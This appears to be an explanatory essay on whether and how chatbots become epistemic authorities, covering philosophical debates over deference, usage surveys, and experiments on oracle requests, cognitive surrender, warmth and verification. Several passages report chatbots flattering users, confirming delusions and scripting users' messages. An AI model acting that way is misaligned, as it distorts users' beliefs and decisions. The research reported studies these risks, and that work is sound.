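# How AI Systems Become Epistemic Authorities: Reliance, Influence on Beliefs and Formal Models

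## What is an epistemic authority, and can an AI be one?

An epistemic authority is a source whose word a person takes as a reason to believe something, instead of working it out themselves. People treat doctors, lawyers and auditors this way, usually without being able to follow the reasoning behind their advice. Many people now ask chatbots the same questions. Chatbots are built on large language models (LLMs), which are systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Philosophers in social epistemology, the study of how people come to know things through others, disagree about whether such a system can be an epistemic authority. Since before chatbots existed, they have also disagreed about how far people should defer to any authority.

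Suppose a woman wakes with a numb hand and asks a chatbot whether the symptom is serious. The answer is that she has probably slept on a nerve and can wait two days before seeing anyone, so she waits. This is reliance, which means acting or judging on a source's output, whether or not one claims to trust it. Trust is a person's expectation that a source is right or well-meaning, and reliance and trust can each occur without the other. She may doubt the answer and wait anyway because the clinic is shut, or expect it to be right and still ring a doctor. Deference means adopting a source's judgement in place of one's own. She defers to the chatbot if she had feared a stroke and now, because of the answer, thinks a trapped nerve is the likely cause. If she waits but still fears a stroke, she has relied on the chatbot without deferring to it.

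Some philosophers would object to the word "trust" here. Koskinen (2023), writing about scientists who use AI, argues that AI applications are not agents of the kind one can trust, so people can only rely on them, and do so blindly because the systems are opaque. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) uses the word more broadly, treating epistemic trust as a propensity to accept information as true or as a guide to action. Surveys and experiments can measure trust in this broad sense, but a user's trust does not establish whether the chatbot deserves it.

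Where a question has a numerical answer, researchers can also measure how far advice moves a person. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, receives the advice 200 and settles on 160 has moved 60 of the 100 units between the first guess and the advice, which gives a weight of 0.6. A weight of 0 means the person kept the first guess, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the advice fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first guess. A high weight is not a sign of error. If the true figure was 200, the person in this example erred by moving too little.

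### Replacing one's own reasons, or adding to them

Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) gives the strictest answer to how much weight a person should give an adviser who knows better. She adapts Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, applying it to belief instead of action. On her view, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" for or against believing it, rather than being added to them. Philosophers call this preemption. A companion condition, content-independence, is that if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite. I still use my own judgement to decide whom to believe. Deferring is justified by my conscientious judgement that I am more likely to form beliefs that survive my later reflection if I believe what the authority believes than if I work things out alone.

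On the rival total evidence view, an authority's belief is one more piece of evidence, possibly a very strong one, that the person weighs together with her other evidence.

The two views can recommend different probabilities. Suppose the woman puts the chance that her numbness is harmless at 30%, and an adviser whom she rightly regards as her superior on such matters puts it at 90%. On Zagzebski's view she should move to 90%, a weight of advice of 1, and give her own 30% no weight. On the evidence view the result depends largely on whether she knows something that the adviser does not. If both started from even odds and then looked at independent evidence, under probability theory she should multiply their odds. Hers are 3 to 7 and the adviser's are 9 to 1, so the product is 27 to 7, or about 79%. If the adviser has already taken account of everything she knows, her 30% adds no information,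 and she should move to 90% on the evidence view too.

The same calculation raises a problem for replacement when the two parties agree. Christoph Jäger (2015) uses this kind of case against Zagzebski in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*. If the woman and the adviser had each reached 90% from independent evidence, the combined odds would be 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. Replacement leaves her at 90% because it discards evidence that supports her belief.

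The track-record argument supports replacement. If a source reliably outperforms you, giving your own judgement some weight only lowers your accuracy towards what you would achieve alone. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) traces this argument to Raz and Zagzebski. Suppose an adviser is right on 90 of every 100 yes-or-no questions and a person is right on 70, with unrelated errors. They will disagree on 34 questions, of which the adviser will be right on 27 and the person on 7. Someone who always sides with the adviser scores 90, while someone who backs herself in half of the disagreements, with no clue as to which half, scores 80. But she can score above 90 if she has a clue to which 7 questions the adviser gets wrong and she gets right. The woman has such a clue if she fell on her wrist the day before and forgot to mention it.

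Jennifer Lackey, the most persistent critic of replacement, argues in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that people should not have a general policy of either adding an authority's reasons to their own or replacing their own with them. Her most serious objection concerns bad authorities. Someone raised in an irrational or corrupt community has learned to trust the wrong people, and replacement requires her to set aside the reasons that might have shown her this. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) applies the objection to experts who prey on the people who defer to them. The problem is worse if the reason to defer is content-independent, so that it doesn't depend on what the authority says. If a doctor who has always given sensible advice prescribes 4,000 pills a day, the patient seems to have the same reason to trust this prescription as all the earlier ones.

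Defenders reply that an expert's judgement does not replace all of a layperson's own reasons. Thomas Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* (2021) considers outrageous judgements, such as a trusted expert's forecast that it will rain millstones tomorrow. Grundmann holds that laypeople can always use reasons from outside the expert's domain to assess whether someone still deserves to be their authority. So the patient can ask, without doing any pharmacology, whether other doctors prescribe anything similar or whether hers has lost his licence. This seems a good answer when one expert goes wrong among many sound ones. It is much weaker in Lackey's corrupt community, where the other experts a doubter might consult have the same faults. Lackey also uses the example of the predatory expert against amended versions of preemption, not only the original.

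Lange thinks all these worries grow when the authority is an AI. Its reasoning is opaque, and it often lacks the cues that reveal a human expert's mistakes, such as hesitation or a visible slip in logic. A good general record can also lead users to assume that the system has already considered everything they know, and full replacement would be harmless only if that were true. Lange therefore counts an AI's output as a contributory reason and proposes a rule. Users should defer by default, but withhold or revisit deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, if there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring error, if a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or if they have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. In practice, this comes close to full replacement with exceptions. Only the last exception takes account of the user's own view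 of the question, and the woman with the sore wrist would need that one.

### Can a system without beliefs be an authority?

By the standard definition, an epistemic authority knows or understands more about a subject than a novice does, and passes on that knowledge or understanding through testimony. Knowing requires belief, and testifying, on most accounts, requires an intention to communicate. If LLMs have neither beliefs nor such intentions, they cannot be authorities, even if their answers are very good.

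In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald thinks this result is hard to reconcile with how closely a user's relation to an LLM resembles a novice's relation to an expert. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) sets out three options, which are to deny that LLMs are epistemic authorities, to attribute beliefs to them, or to change the definition. Hauswald changes the definition. On his account, a user defers to an LLM by treating its outputs as indicators of truth that are strong enough for the user to adopt the attitude they suggest. The outputs are fit for this to the extent that they are reliably related to the truth. This account is functional, since it depends on the role the source plays for the user and not on what happens inside the source. Lange also rejects definitions that require belief, arguing that they must be wrong because AI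 systems so plainly serve as authorities already.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, replies that Hauswald's definition is much too broad. Tree rings reliably indicate a tree's age, so they would count as an epistemic authority, and the term would mean no more than reliability. The objection counts against the definition but not against relying on the source, since a forester who counts the rings and believes the total is doing nothing wrong. Bell himself doubts that redefining authority helps anyone decide, for instance, which of two conflicting chatbots to believe. He would rather treat an AI as if it were a human witness for the purpose of a particular question, and check that no known difference between the two undermines the comparison. People judge rival human experts by track records, consensus and signs of bias. These bear on whether a source is likely to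 be correct, whether or not it has an inner life, so on Bell's reasoning they also apply to rival chatbots.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue against the view of some scholars that people have an obligation to rely on AI systems because they predict so well. Expertise, they reply, involves understanding, along with intellectual abilities that these systems do not display. But they argue that when a person properly takes an AI system into her own thinking, the two can form a hybrid agent that is both an expert and an authority. A radiologist working with an image classifier might qualify, for example, though the classifier alone would not. According to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* notice, the paper allows AI by itself only a weak authority in certain contexts. AI could have such authority without being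 an expert, because an expert must surpass most of the community, while an authority need only be better placed than the person who consults it. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, build on a similar distinction. They argue that the popular comparison between AI and experts was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert, and that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

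Mizrahi raises a separate objection, that LLMs cannot take responsibility for their outputs and so do not merit the respect owed to an authority. He also argues that they are "bullshit machines", in the philosophers' sense of producing talk without regard for its truth. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. By that standard, the woman would have more justification for relying on a hospital's chatbot, if the hospital vouched for its answers, than on the same model offered with a general disclaimer. This difference seems to matter for whom she could blame, but it is less clear that it affects what she should believe, since the two chatbots might be equally accurate.

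The broadest case against AI authority comes from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. An LLM generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. They argue that this procedure ranks continuations by likelihood but doesn't distinguish true ones from false ones. Even "I'm not sure" is, in their view, just another continuation rather than a report of how confident the model is. They coin the term "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation. The user gets an answer and the feeling of knowing without anyone having evaluated the answer, whereas a search engine would at least have given them a list of documents to compare.

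They distinguish epistemia from automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence that the user has or could easily get. In their view, talking about bias or misplaced trust assumes that the source could in principle have deserved trust. An LLM doesn't form, hold or revise beliefs, so it has no judgement to defer to, and epistemia persists even when every answer is accurate.

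A patient who defers to a doctor also skips the evaluation, and on Zagzebski's view she is right to. If deferring to a chatbot is different, it must be because the doctor did the evaluating for the patient and the model did not. But people reasonably accept a thermometer's readings because others have tested it, even though it evaluates nothing and holds no beliefs. Quattrociocchi et al. allow that a model's answers are grounded when its learned probabilities coincide with the facts, or when outside mechanisms constrain it. How often and how reliably that happens in a given field is an empirical question that an argument from architecture cannot settle. Some of their evidence is empirical, such as poor results on causal reasoning and sarcasm, but it comes from models of 2025 and earlier. Their premise is also disputable, since Bell notes that some philosophers are willing to attribute mental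 states even to current systems.

### What would justify deference

The case for Hauswald's side depends on the source's track record. The simplest reason to defer to a source is that it is right more often than you are. If the woman judges such symptoms correctly 60% of the time and the chatbot 80%, she does better to believe it, whether or not it believes anything. Defenders of this argument must show that the figures hold for questions like hers, worded as ordinary people word them, and that she has good reason to accept the figures. Her own accuracy may also be the wrong comparison, because if a nurse she can phone is right 90% of the time, she should call the nurse instead. Some errors also matter more than others, and a source could be right more often overall and still miss more strokes. Lange concedes that few current AI systems easily meet his conditions, though he thinks narrow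 medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical validation. A general chatbot has no such narrow scope, because it takes questions about anything.

The sceptics have to show more than that an AI system lacks beliefs. They could show that a system without understanding fails in unusual cases where the user cannot detect the error, so its average record misleads her. Or they could show that a true belief from such a source lacks something she needs, such as reasons she can apply when her symptoms change. Ferrario and his colleagues need a further argument, because a hybrid of person and machine could be an expert without being more accurate than the machine alone.

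Both sides also need to specify what has the record, because a model's answers depend on more than the model itself. They also depend on its training data, the feedback developers used to adjust it afterwards, the system prompt (standing instructions that a company gives the model before the user writes anything), any web pages or documents fetched for it, its memory of earlier conversations, and the user's messages. "Effective input distribution" is used here as a working term for this whole mix, though it isn't a standard one. Different parties can change different parts of the mix, often without the user seeing, and a record earned with one mix is only weak evidence about another. The woman who leaves out her fall, and the neighbour who mentions his to the same model under a different system prompt, are in effect consulting different sources.

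## How often do people hand their judgements to chatbots?

Many people now ask chatbots for advice, especially the young. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The research institute RAND asked American adolescents and young adults whether they turn to chatbots for advice when they feel sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The share who do rose from around 13% in early 2025 to 19% in the latest survey (AAPP, *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots For Mental Health*).

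The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions with LLMs, including people who chat with a model only to amuse themselves. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, 53% of this group seek advice about dealing with other people, which works out to roughly 14% of adult internet users.

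These surveys count how many people consult chatbots, so someone who once asked about a quarrel counts the same as someone who asks every day whether to leave her husband. They also don't separate users who want a verdict from those who want help reaching their own. Researchers have to look at what people type to tell the two groups apart.

### Asking for a verdict, or for help in reaching one

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, sorted real messages by this difference. They focused on subjective personal questions, where the answer depends partly on the user's own values and circumstances. They count a message as treating the model as an oracle if the user asks it to supply the interpretation, judgement, decision or wording, but not if she asks for information or technical help that she can use to form her own judgement. Their typology also separates questions about what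 to believe from questions about what to do, which gives four tasks, each with an oracle role and a non-oracle role for the model.

| Task | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: does this text mean she is upset? | Contextualizer: what are a few ways to read this text? |
| Belief: judging what is right or fair | Evaluator: was my manager unfair to criticise me? | Deliberator: what might make such criticism fair or unfair? |
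| Action: choosing | Decision-maker: what should my fitness goals be? | Strategist: how could I go about setting fitness goals? |
| Action: writing | Ghost-writer: write a text telling her I can't come | Editor: make my draft warmer but still firm |

An LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave each message one of the eight roles or marked it as not applicable. Two human annotators checked a sample of 219 messages, and each agreed with 78% of the model's oracle labels. The model was much less reliable on the Interpreter role. Of 30 messages it labelled Interpreter, one annotator agreed on 9 and the other on 14. The annotators put many of the rest under Evaluator, which is also an oracle role, or under no role.

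The labels describe how people word a request, which is weak evidence of deference. A man who asks whether his manager was unfair may want another opinion besides his wife's. Cheng and colleagues accept this in the revised version of their paper, where they say that they measured prompts, not what users did with the answers, and that they take no position on which questions are reasonable to outsource.

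### Is oracle use growing?

The researchers first applied the typology to more than 68,000 public prompts. Most came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024, which they filtered for English prompts with some personal element. The other 8,526 came from ThoughtTrace, a set of conversations that 1,058 people had with various models in 2026. Only 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts fitted any of the eight roles. Of those that did, more than 90% of the questions about beliefs in both collections were oracle requests, compared with between 44% and 56% of the requests about actions.

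The figure for beliefs probably reflects how people ordinarily speak as well as how much they rely on chatbots. Someone puzzled by a text message would ask a friend "Does this mean she's upset?", even a friend they expected to argue with. People rarely ask anyone for a list of possible interpretations.

In WildChat, the Interpreter and Evaluator roles each took up a growing share of personal questions over time, with a correlation of 0.55 for both (a perfectly steady rise would give 1). The Strategist role's share fell (−0.72). When the researchers measured the roles as a share of all prompts, only the rise in Interpreter remained statistically significant.

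A longer record came from 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and donated their chat histories. The histories contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026, of which 30,645 were personal questions. Among the personal questions, the oracle share rose strongly, with a correlation of 0.80. Among all messages, it rose from 7.3% in the earliest quarter to 13.0% in the latest, but this trend was not statistically significant. The earliest quarter has only 82 messages from 3 people, while the latest has 23,714 from all 52, so the share could have risen simply because heavier oracle users joined later.

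Following each donor over time avoids that problem and gives a less dramatic result. The oracle share of a given person's messages stayed roughly flat, partly because donors asked for less ghost-writing over time. Without the writing tasks, the odds that a message was an oracle request grew by about 30% a year. Over the last two years of data, the odds that a message asked for an evaluation grew by 81% a year for work and doubled each year for relationships. Requests for a decision showed no significant change in either area. So the best evidence of growth is for questions like "was I wrong?", and there is little sign that individuals increasingly let chatbots choose for them.

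The first version of the paper concluded from the overall trends that people are increasingly offloading beliefs, judgements and decisions to AI. The revised version warns that the data cannot fully separate changes in users' behaviour from changes in the models and in who uses them.

In ThoughtTrace, people under 34 made significantly more oracle requests than older people. The donated histories showed the same pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant in a sample of 52 people. Heavier use by young people doesn't necessarily mean they trust AI more. In its 2026 survey with Bentley University, Gallup found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

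### What the donors thought they were doing

Before uploading their histories, the donors reported which of the eight roles they had used in the previous six months and ranked them by frequency. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. Donors ranked an oracle role in the bottom three or left it out in 48% of the cases where it was among their top three in the logs, compared with 17% for non-oracle roles. As a group, they ranked Decision-maker fourth, though it came first in the logs, and Deliberator second, though it came second to last.

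Part of this gap may be due to the questionnaire. It described the Deliberator role as helping the user get more information to make a judgement, which also fits plenty of ordinary fact-finding that the labelling model would have marked as not applicable. Donors who ticked that box were therefore not necessarily wrong about their own use. Still, 35 of the 52 expressed surprise when they saw their results, and one was startled to learn that they had asked the AI what to think or do in two-thirds of their personal requests.

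Their reactions were otherwise mixed. Asked for one change they would make, 19 said they would treat chatbots less as oracles, which was the most common answer. But 25 thought they used AI about the right amount, and 23 thought they used it too much. On personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between being told what to do and being helped to reach their own conclusion, 22 leaned towards help, and only 6 leaned towards being told what to do.

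### What prompts people to ask for verdicts

Cheng and colleagues also looked for causes, using two studies in which people talked to chatbots. In the first, 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to ask for a raise or contact a lost friend. Some knew they were talking to an AI. The others believed they were talking to another participant, but their partner was an LLM playing a human. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the declared AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human.

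The label alone may not explain the difference, because a model playing a human may also reply differently. Surprisingly, participants changed their minds about the decision by similar amounts whether their partner was declared to be an AI or presented as a human, and they rated both partners as similarly trustworthy. People who made at least one oracle request shifted more than those who made none, but they may have been less settled to begin with.

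Participants in the AI group had also described AI with a metaphor before the conversation began. Each additional standard deviation of warmth in the metaphor was associated with 55% higher odds of making at least one oracle request. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not assign people their views of AI. Positive metaphors showed a similar but weaker association, which was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded writing requests.

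The second study reused 95,405 messages from an experiment in which 1,015 people talked to a chatbot over three weeks. The experimenters had randomly assigned each person a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed the user, a challenging one that contradicted the user, or a balanced one. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot and 5.5% to the challenging one, compared with 4.4% to the balanced one, a difference of about one request per hundred messages. Contradiction raised the rate about as much as flattery did, so the cause may be that both chatbots took sides.

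The first version of the paper also stressed that oracle use rose significantly over the three weeks with the sycophantic chatbot but not with the balanced one. A significant trend in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the two trends differ. The revised version reports a direct test, which found no significant difference (p = 0.99).

The paper's suggested remedy also looks weaker after revision. The researchers trained four small open-weight models to answer personal questions without giving a verdict, and 198 people compared the new answers with the originals. People chose the new answer 46% of the time when simply asked which they preferred, and 53% of the time when told to suppose that they wanted to reason for themselves. Apparently many people like a verdict even when given that instruction. In the first version, the researchers reported that people in the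 second group preferred the new answers, but in the revised version they add that 53% does not differ significantly from chance.

### When handing over a judgement could do harm

A request for a verdict may be harmless, so Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with more serious warning signs. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The team analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using LLMs to rate and summarise them so that no researcher had to read users' messages. They rated three kinds of risk from none to severe:

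- **Reality distortion potential:** the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance because Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot.
- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgements to Claude, for instance by regularly asking it whether she is a good person.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values, for instance by sending her partner messages that Claude has scripted word for word.

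They also rated "authority projection", or treating the AI as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive. In mild cases, a user tells Claude that it is the expert on some subject. In severe cases, the user calls it "Master" and asks permission for everyday decisions. The researchers count this as an amplifying factor, which may make distortion more likely but isn't a distortion itself. They note that people commonly and appropriately treat doctors as authorities.

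Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health and wellness. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

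These rates are far lower than the share of oracle requests in the donated histories because the threshold is much higher. If a user asked Claude once whether to send a message now, that would count as an oracle request, but only as mild action distortion potential. A severe rating requires the user to outsource many decisions across different parts of life.

Even a severe rating does not establish harm. Sharma and colleagues compare the situation with a visit to a doctor, who controls both the patient's treatment and much of what she understands about her illness. The doctor could therefore mislead her, but she is not harmed if he acts in what she considers her best interest. Similarly, a message that Claude drafts may say exactly what the user wanted to say. The researchers usually could not tell, because a transcript seldom reveals the user's values.

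They also searched for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since a user who regrets a message a week later may never tell Claude. The ratings also include false positives, such as conversations flagged for authority projection in which users had ordered Claude to call *them* "Master".

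### Why ratings from users may mislead

Anthropic does not normally keep conversations long enough to show a trend, so the researchers used more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe distortion potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Risky topics became more common, which explains part of the rise, but the share also rose within those topics.

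However, people choose which conversations to rate, and their reasons may change. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 rated conversations carry a risk of distortion and another 500 are complaints about plain mistakes. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, the same 10 conversations are now among 600, and their share rises from 1% to 1.7% even though no one is using Claude differently. The researchers mention this possibility and others, such as users becoming more willing to disclose their troubles. The observed rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it.

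Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. Approval was also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, which suggests that they had not noticed the beliefs were false. It was well below average where their actions or value judgements had been distorted, probably because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's regret.

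Developers often use such ratings to train a preference model, which scores possible answers so that an LLM can learn to give the ones people like. If people like answers that put them at risk, training could make those answers more common. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts designed to get Claude to take over the user's judgement. Picking the answers that a standard preference model scored highest neither reduced this behaviour nor substantially increased it.

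## Why do people accept what a chatbot says?

A person may accept a chatbot's answer because she has good reason to think it is right, because it sounds convincing, or because checking it is too much trouble. Researchers can't separate these causes using conversation logs, since the logs don't show what she would have believed without the chatbot. Experimenters address this by secretly choosing when a chatbot will be wrong and comparing its users with people who work alone.

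### When the chatbot is secretly wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments of this kind with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the assistant randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

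In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and got 45.8% of the answers right. Another 238 people, who could consult the assistant, got 71.0% right when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including questions on which they never opened it. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

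Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it. Across their three experiments, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong followed it 73.2% of the time. They overruled it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overruled it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time.

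The 73.2% probably overstates surrender, because it would include anyone who had already arrived at 10 cents alone and then saw the assistant agree. The first experiment allows a rough correction. If the assistant made no difference when people left it closed, the fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% came entirely from the 53% of questions on which they consulted it. That is about 27 right answers lost for every 100 times people consulted the assistant when it was wrong. They followed it in about 80 of those 100 cases, so in roughly 50 they would have been wrong anyway.

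Overall, people with the assistant also did better than people who worked alone. The assistant was right about half the time, so its users got about 51% of the answers right. On these figures, access would raise accuracy if the assistant was right more than about 36% of the time.

People with the assistant were about 5 points more accurate than those without it, but 11.7 points more confident, with an average confidence of 77.0% compared with 65.3%. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from the assistant were not significantly less confident than others.

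In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after every question whether they were right. Everyone also answered one question without the assistant.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when working alone | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right answers when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
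| Right answers when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed the assistant after consulting it, when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Overruled the assistant after consulting it, when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |

With rewards and feedback, people overruled wrong answers more than twice as often and did not become more suspicious of right ones. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce surrender. But people also did much better alone, which suggests that they were trying harder on every question. When the assistant was wrong, they still scored 18.7 points lower than when they worked alone, compared with 11.7 points lower without rewards and feedback. The difference could be due to chance, because the figures for working alone rest on one question per person, but there is no sign that the assistant's errors did less damage. The experiment also can't show whether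 the money or the feedback was responsible for the change, since people who got one always got the other. Feedback would have let them learn how often the assistant was wrong.

### How the answer sounds and looks

Chatbots usually answer fluently and without hedging. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, an experiment with medical questions, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that people agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right when its answers contained a first-person hedge like the one in the title. Part of the usual agreement therefore seems to come from wording alone.

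Length has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned. People tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Length may be a sensible cue with human advisers, since someone who can talk about a subject in detail has often studied it, but it is less useful with an LLM, which can write at length about anything.

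Many recent models also show some of their reasoning, or a summary of it, along with the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this display encourages deference in two steps. First, phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the system look like something that thinks, and so could make a judgement on a person's behalf. Second, people defer to it if they also believe that it thinks better than they do. The first step isn't enough because people don't defer to everyone who can think; they wouldn't ask just anyone to interpret a contract, for example. On this view, the display is dangerous because the steps shown may not be the process that produced the answer, which makes them a poor reason to trust it.

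Lack and colleagues did not test this argument experimentally, and they say that visible reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. As evidence, they cite research on related features. In some of it, adding an apparent explanation raised trust even when the content was random. In other studies, explanations led clinicians to give AI advice more weight without helping them tell good advice from bad. Visible reasoning could also reduce deference if a user reads it closely and spots a false step. Shaw and Nave's assistant gave a short explanation with every answer, so we can't tell from their results how many people would have followed an answer without one.

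*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) directly tested the effect of a chatbot's warmth. The study gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and three of the answers were wrong. Some people saw neutral answers. Others saw the same answers with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer.

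Warmth seems to have made people somewhat readier to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers stress that the effect was significant only when the chatbot was wrong, which would make warmth especially harmful, but the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and only just missed significance (p = 0.057). Even a general effect on agreement is uncertain, because it was not significant across all six questions together, and warmth did not significantly change how many questions people got right.

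Friendliness may matter less than apparent ability. In *The Influence of Mental State Attributions on Trust in Large Language Models*, Colombatto and colleagues (2025) asked 410 people which mental capacities an LLM has, then let them revise their choices in a task after seeing its advice. People who thought the LLM was more intelligent took its advice more, but those who thought it was more conscious did not, and those who credited it with more capacity for experience, such as emotions, tended to take its advice less. These results are correlational, but they fit both Lack and colleagues' claim that attributing a mind to a machine does not by itself lead to deference and Yazan and colleagues' finding that people were much less likely to agree with the chatbot when they thought a question was too hard for it.

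### Who checks, and whether it helps

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, time pressure did not make people rely more on a chatbot, as it should if they accept answers to save effort. Some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. They consulted the assistant on 49.9% of questions, slightly less than the 53.9% among people with no time limit, perhaps because asking it also takes time. They followed its wrong answers about as often as the others did. Time pressure mainly hurt people who overruled a wrong answer, because it made them more likely to replace it with another wrong one.

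Yazan and colleagues instead made it easy to check the chatbot's answers. A button under each question opened a Google search, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot. With their consent, a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited at least one ordinary website for every question, and 63 never visited one. Whether someone checked depended almost entirely on the person rather than the question, and people were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong.

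Of the traits that Yazan and colleagues measured, trust in chatbots best predicted whether people checked an answer. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other websites and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. This helped them when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. People who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it. Knowing more about how chatbots work did not predict checking, but it was associated with higher accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers suggest that this knowledge helps people judge what they find rather than prompting them to look.

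Consulting other AI sources, such as a second chatbot or Google's AI summaries, was associated with higher accuracy, while visiting ordinary websites was not. The researchers therefore suggest asking another AI to verify answers, but their more detailed results weaken the case for this. People who consulted more AI sources than others were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more AI sources than they usually did. The higher accuracy may therefore come from some other trait of people who use several AI tools.

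The choice of questions probably also contributed to the poor result for websites. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, and took the wrong options from misleading search results. One question was which country has the most forest per person. The chatbot's wrong answer was French Guiana, which has the most but is a French territory, not a country. Someone who searched the web could easily find a page that seemed to confirm this answer. Web searches might help more when most pages are right. According to Yazan and colleagues, people in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment who searched the web did better and agreed blindly less often, though overall accuracy remained below that of people without AI.

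Outside experiments, people seem to check AI answers much less. Lack and colleagues cite research that found that fewer than 1% of people who see an AI summary in Google search results click on a link to its sources. Many of those searches are probably about trivial things, and participants in an experiment who have just agreed to have their browsing recorded may check more than usual.

### What happens when the user objects

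Another easy way to test an answer is to tell the chatbot that it is wrong and see how it reacts. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied these reactions in 14 models. They wrote 2,310 scenarios in which a user asks a question, receives an answer and then challenges it. The user could dispute the facts, the evidence, the model's competence or the answer's fit with established knowledge. Users who had asked for advice could also dispute the model's right to give it or object that the advice might do harm.

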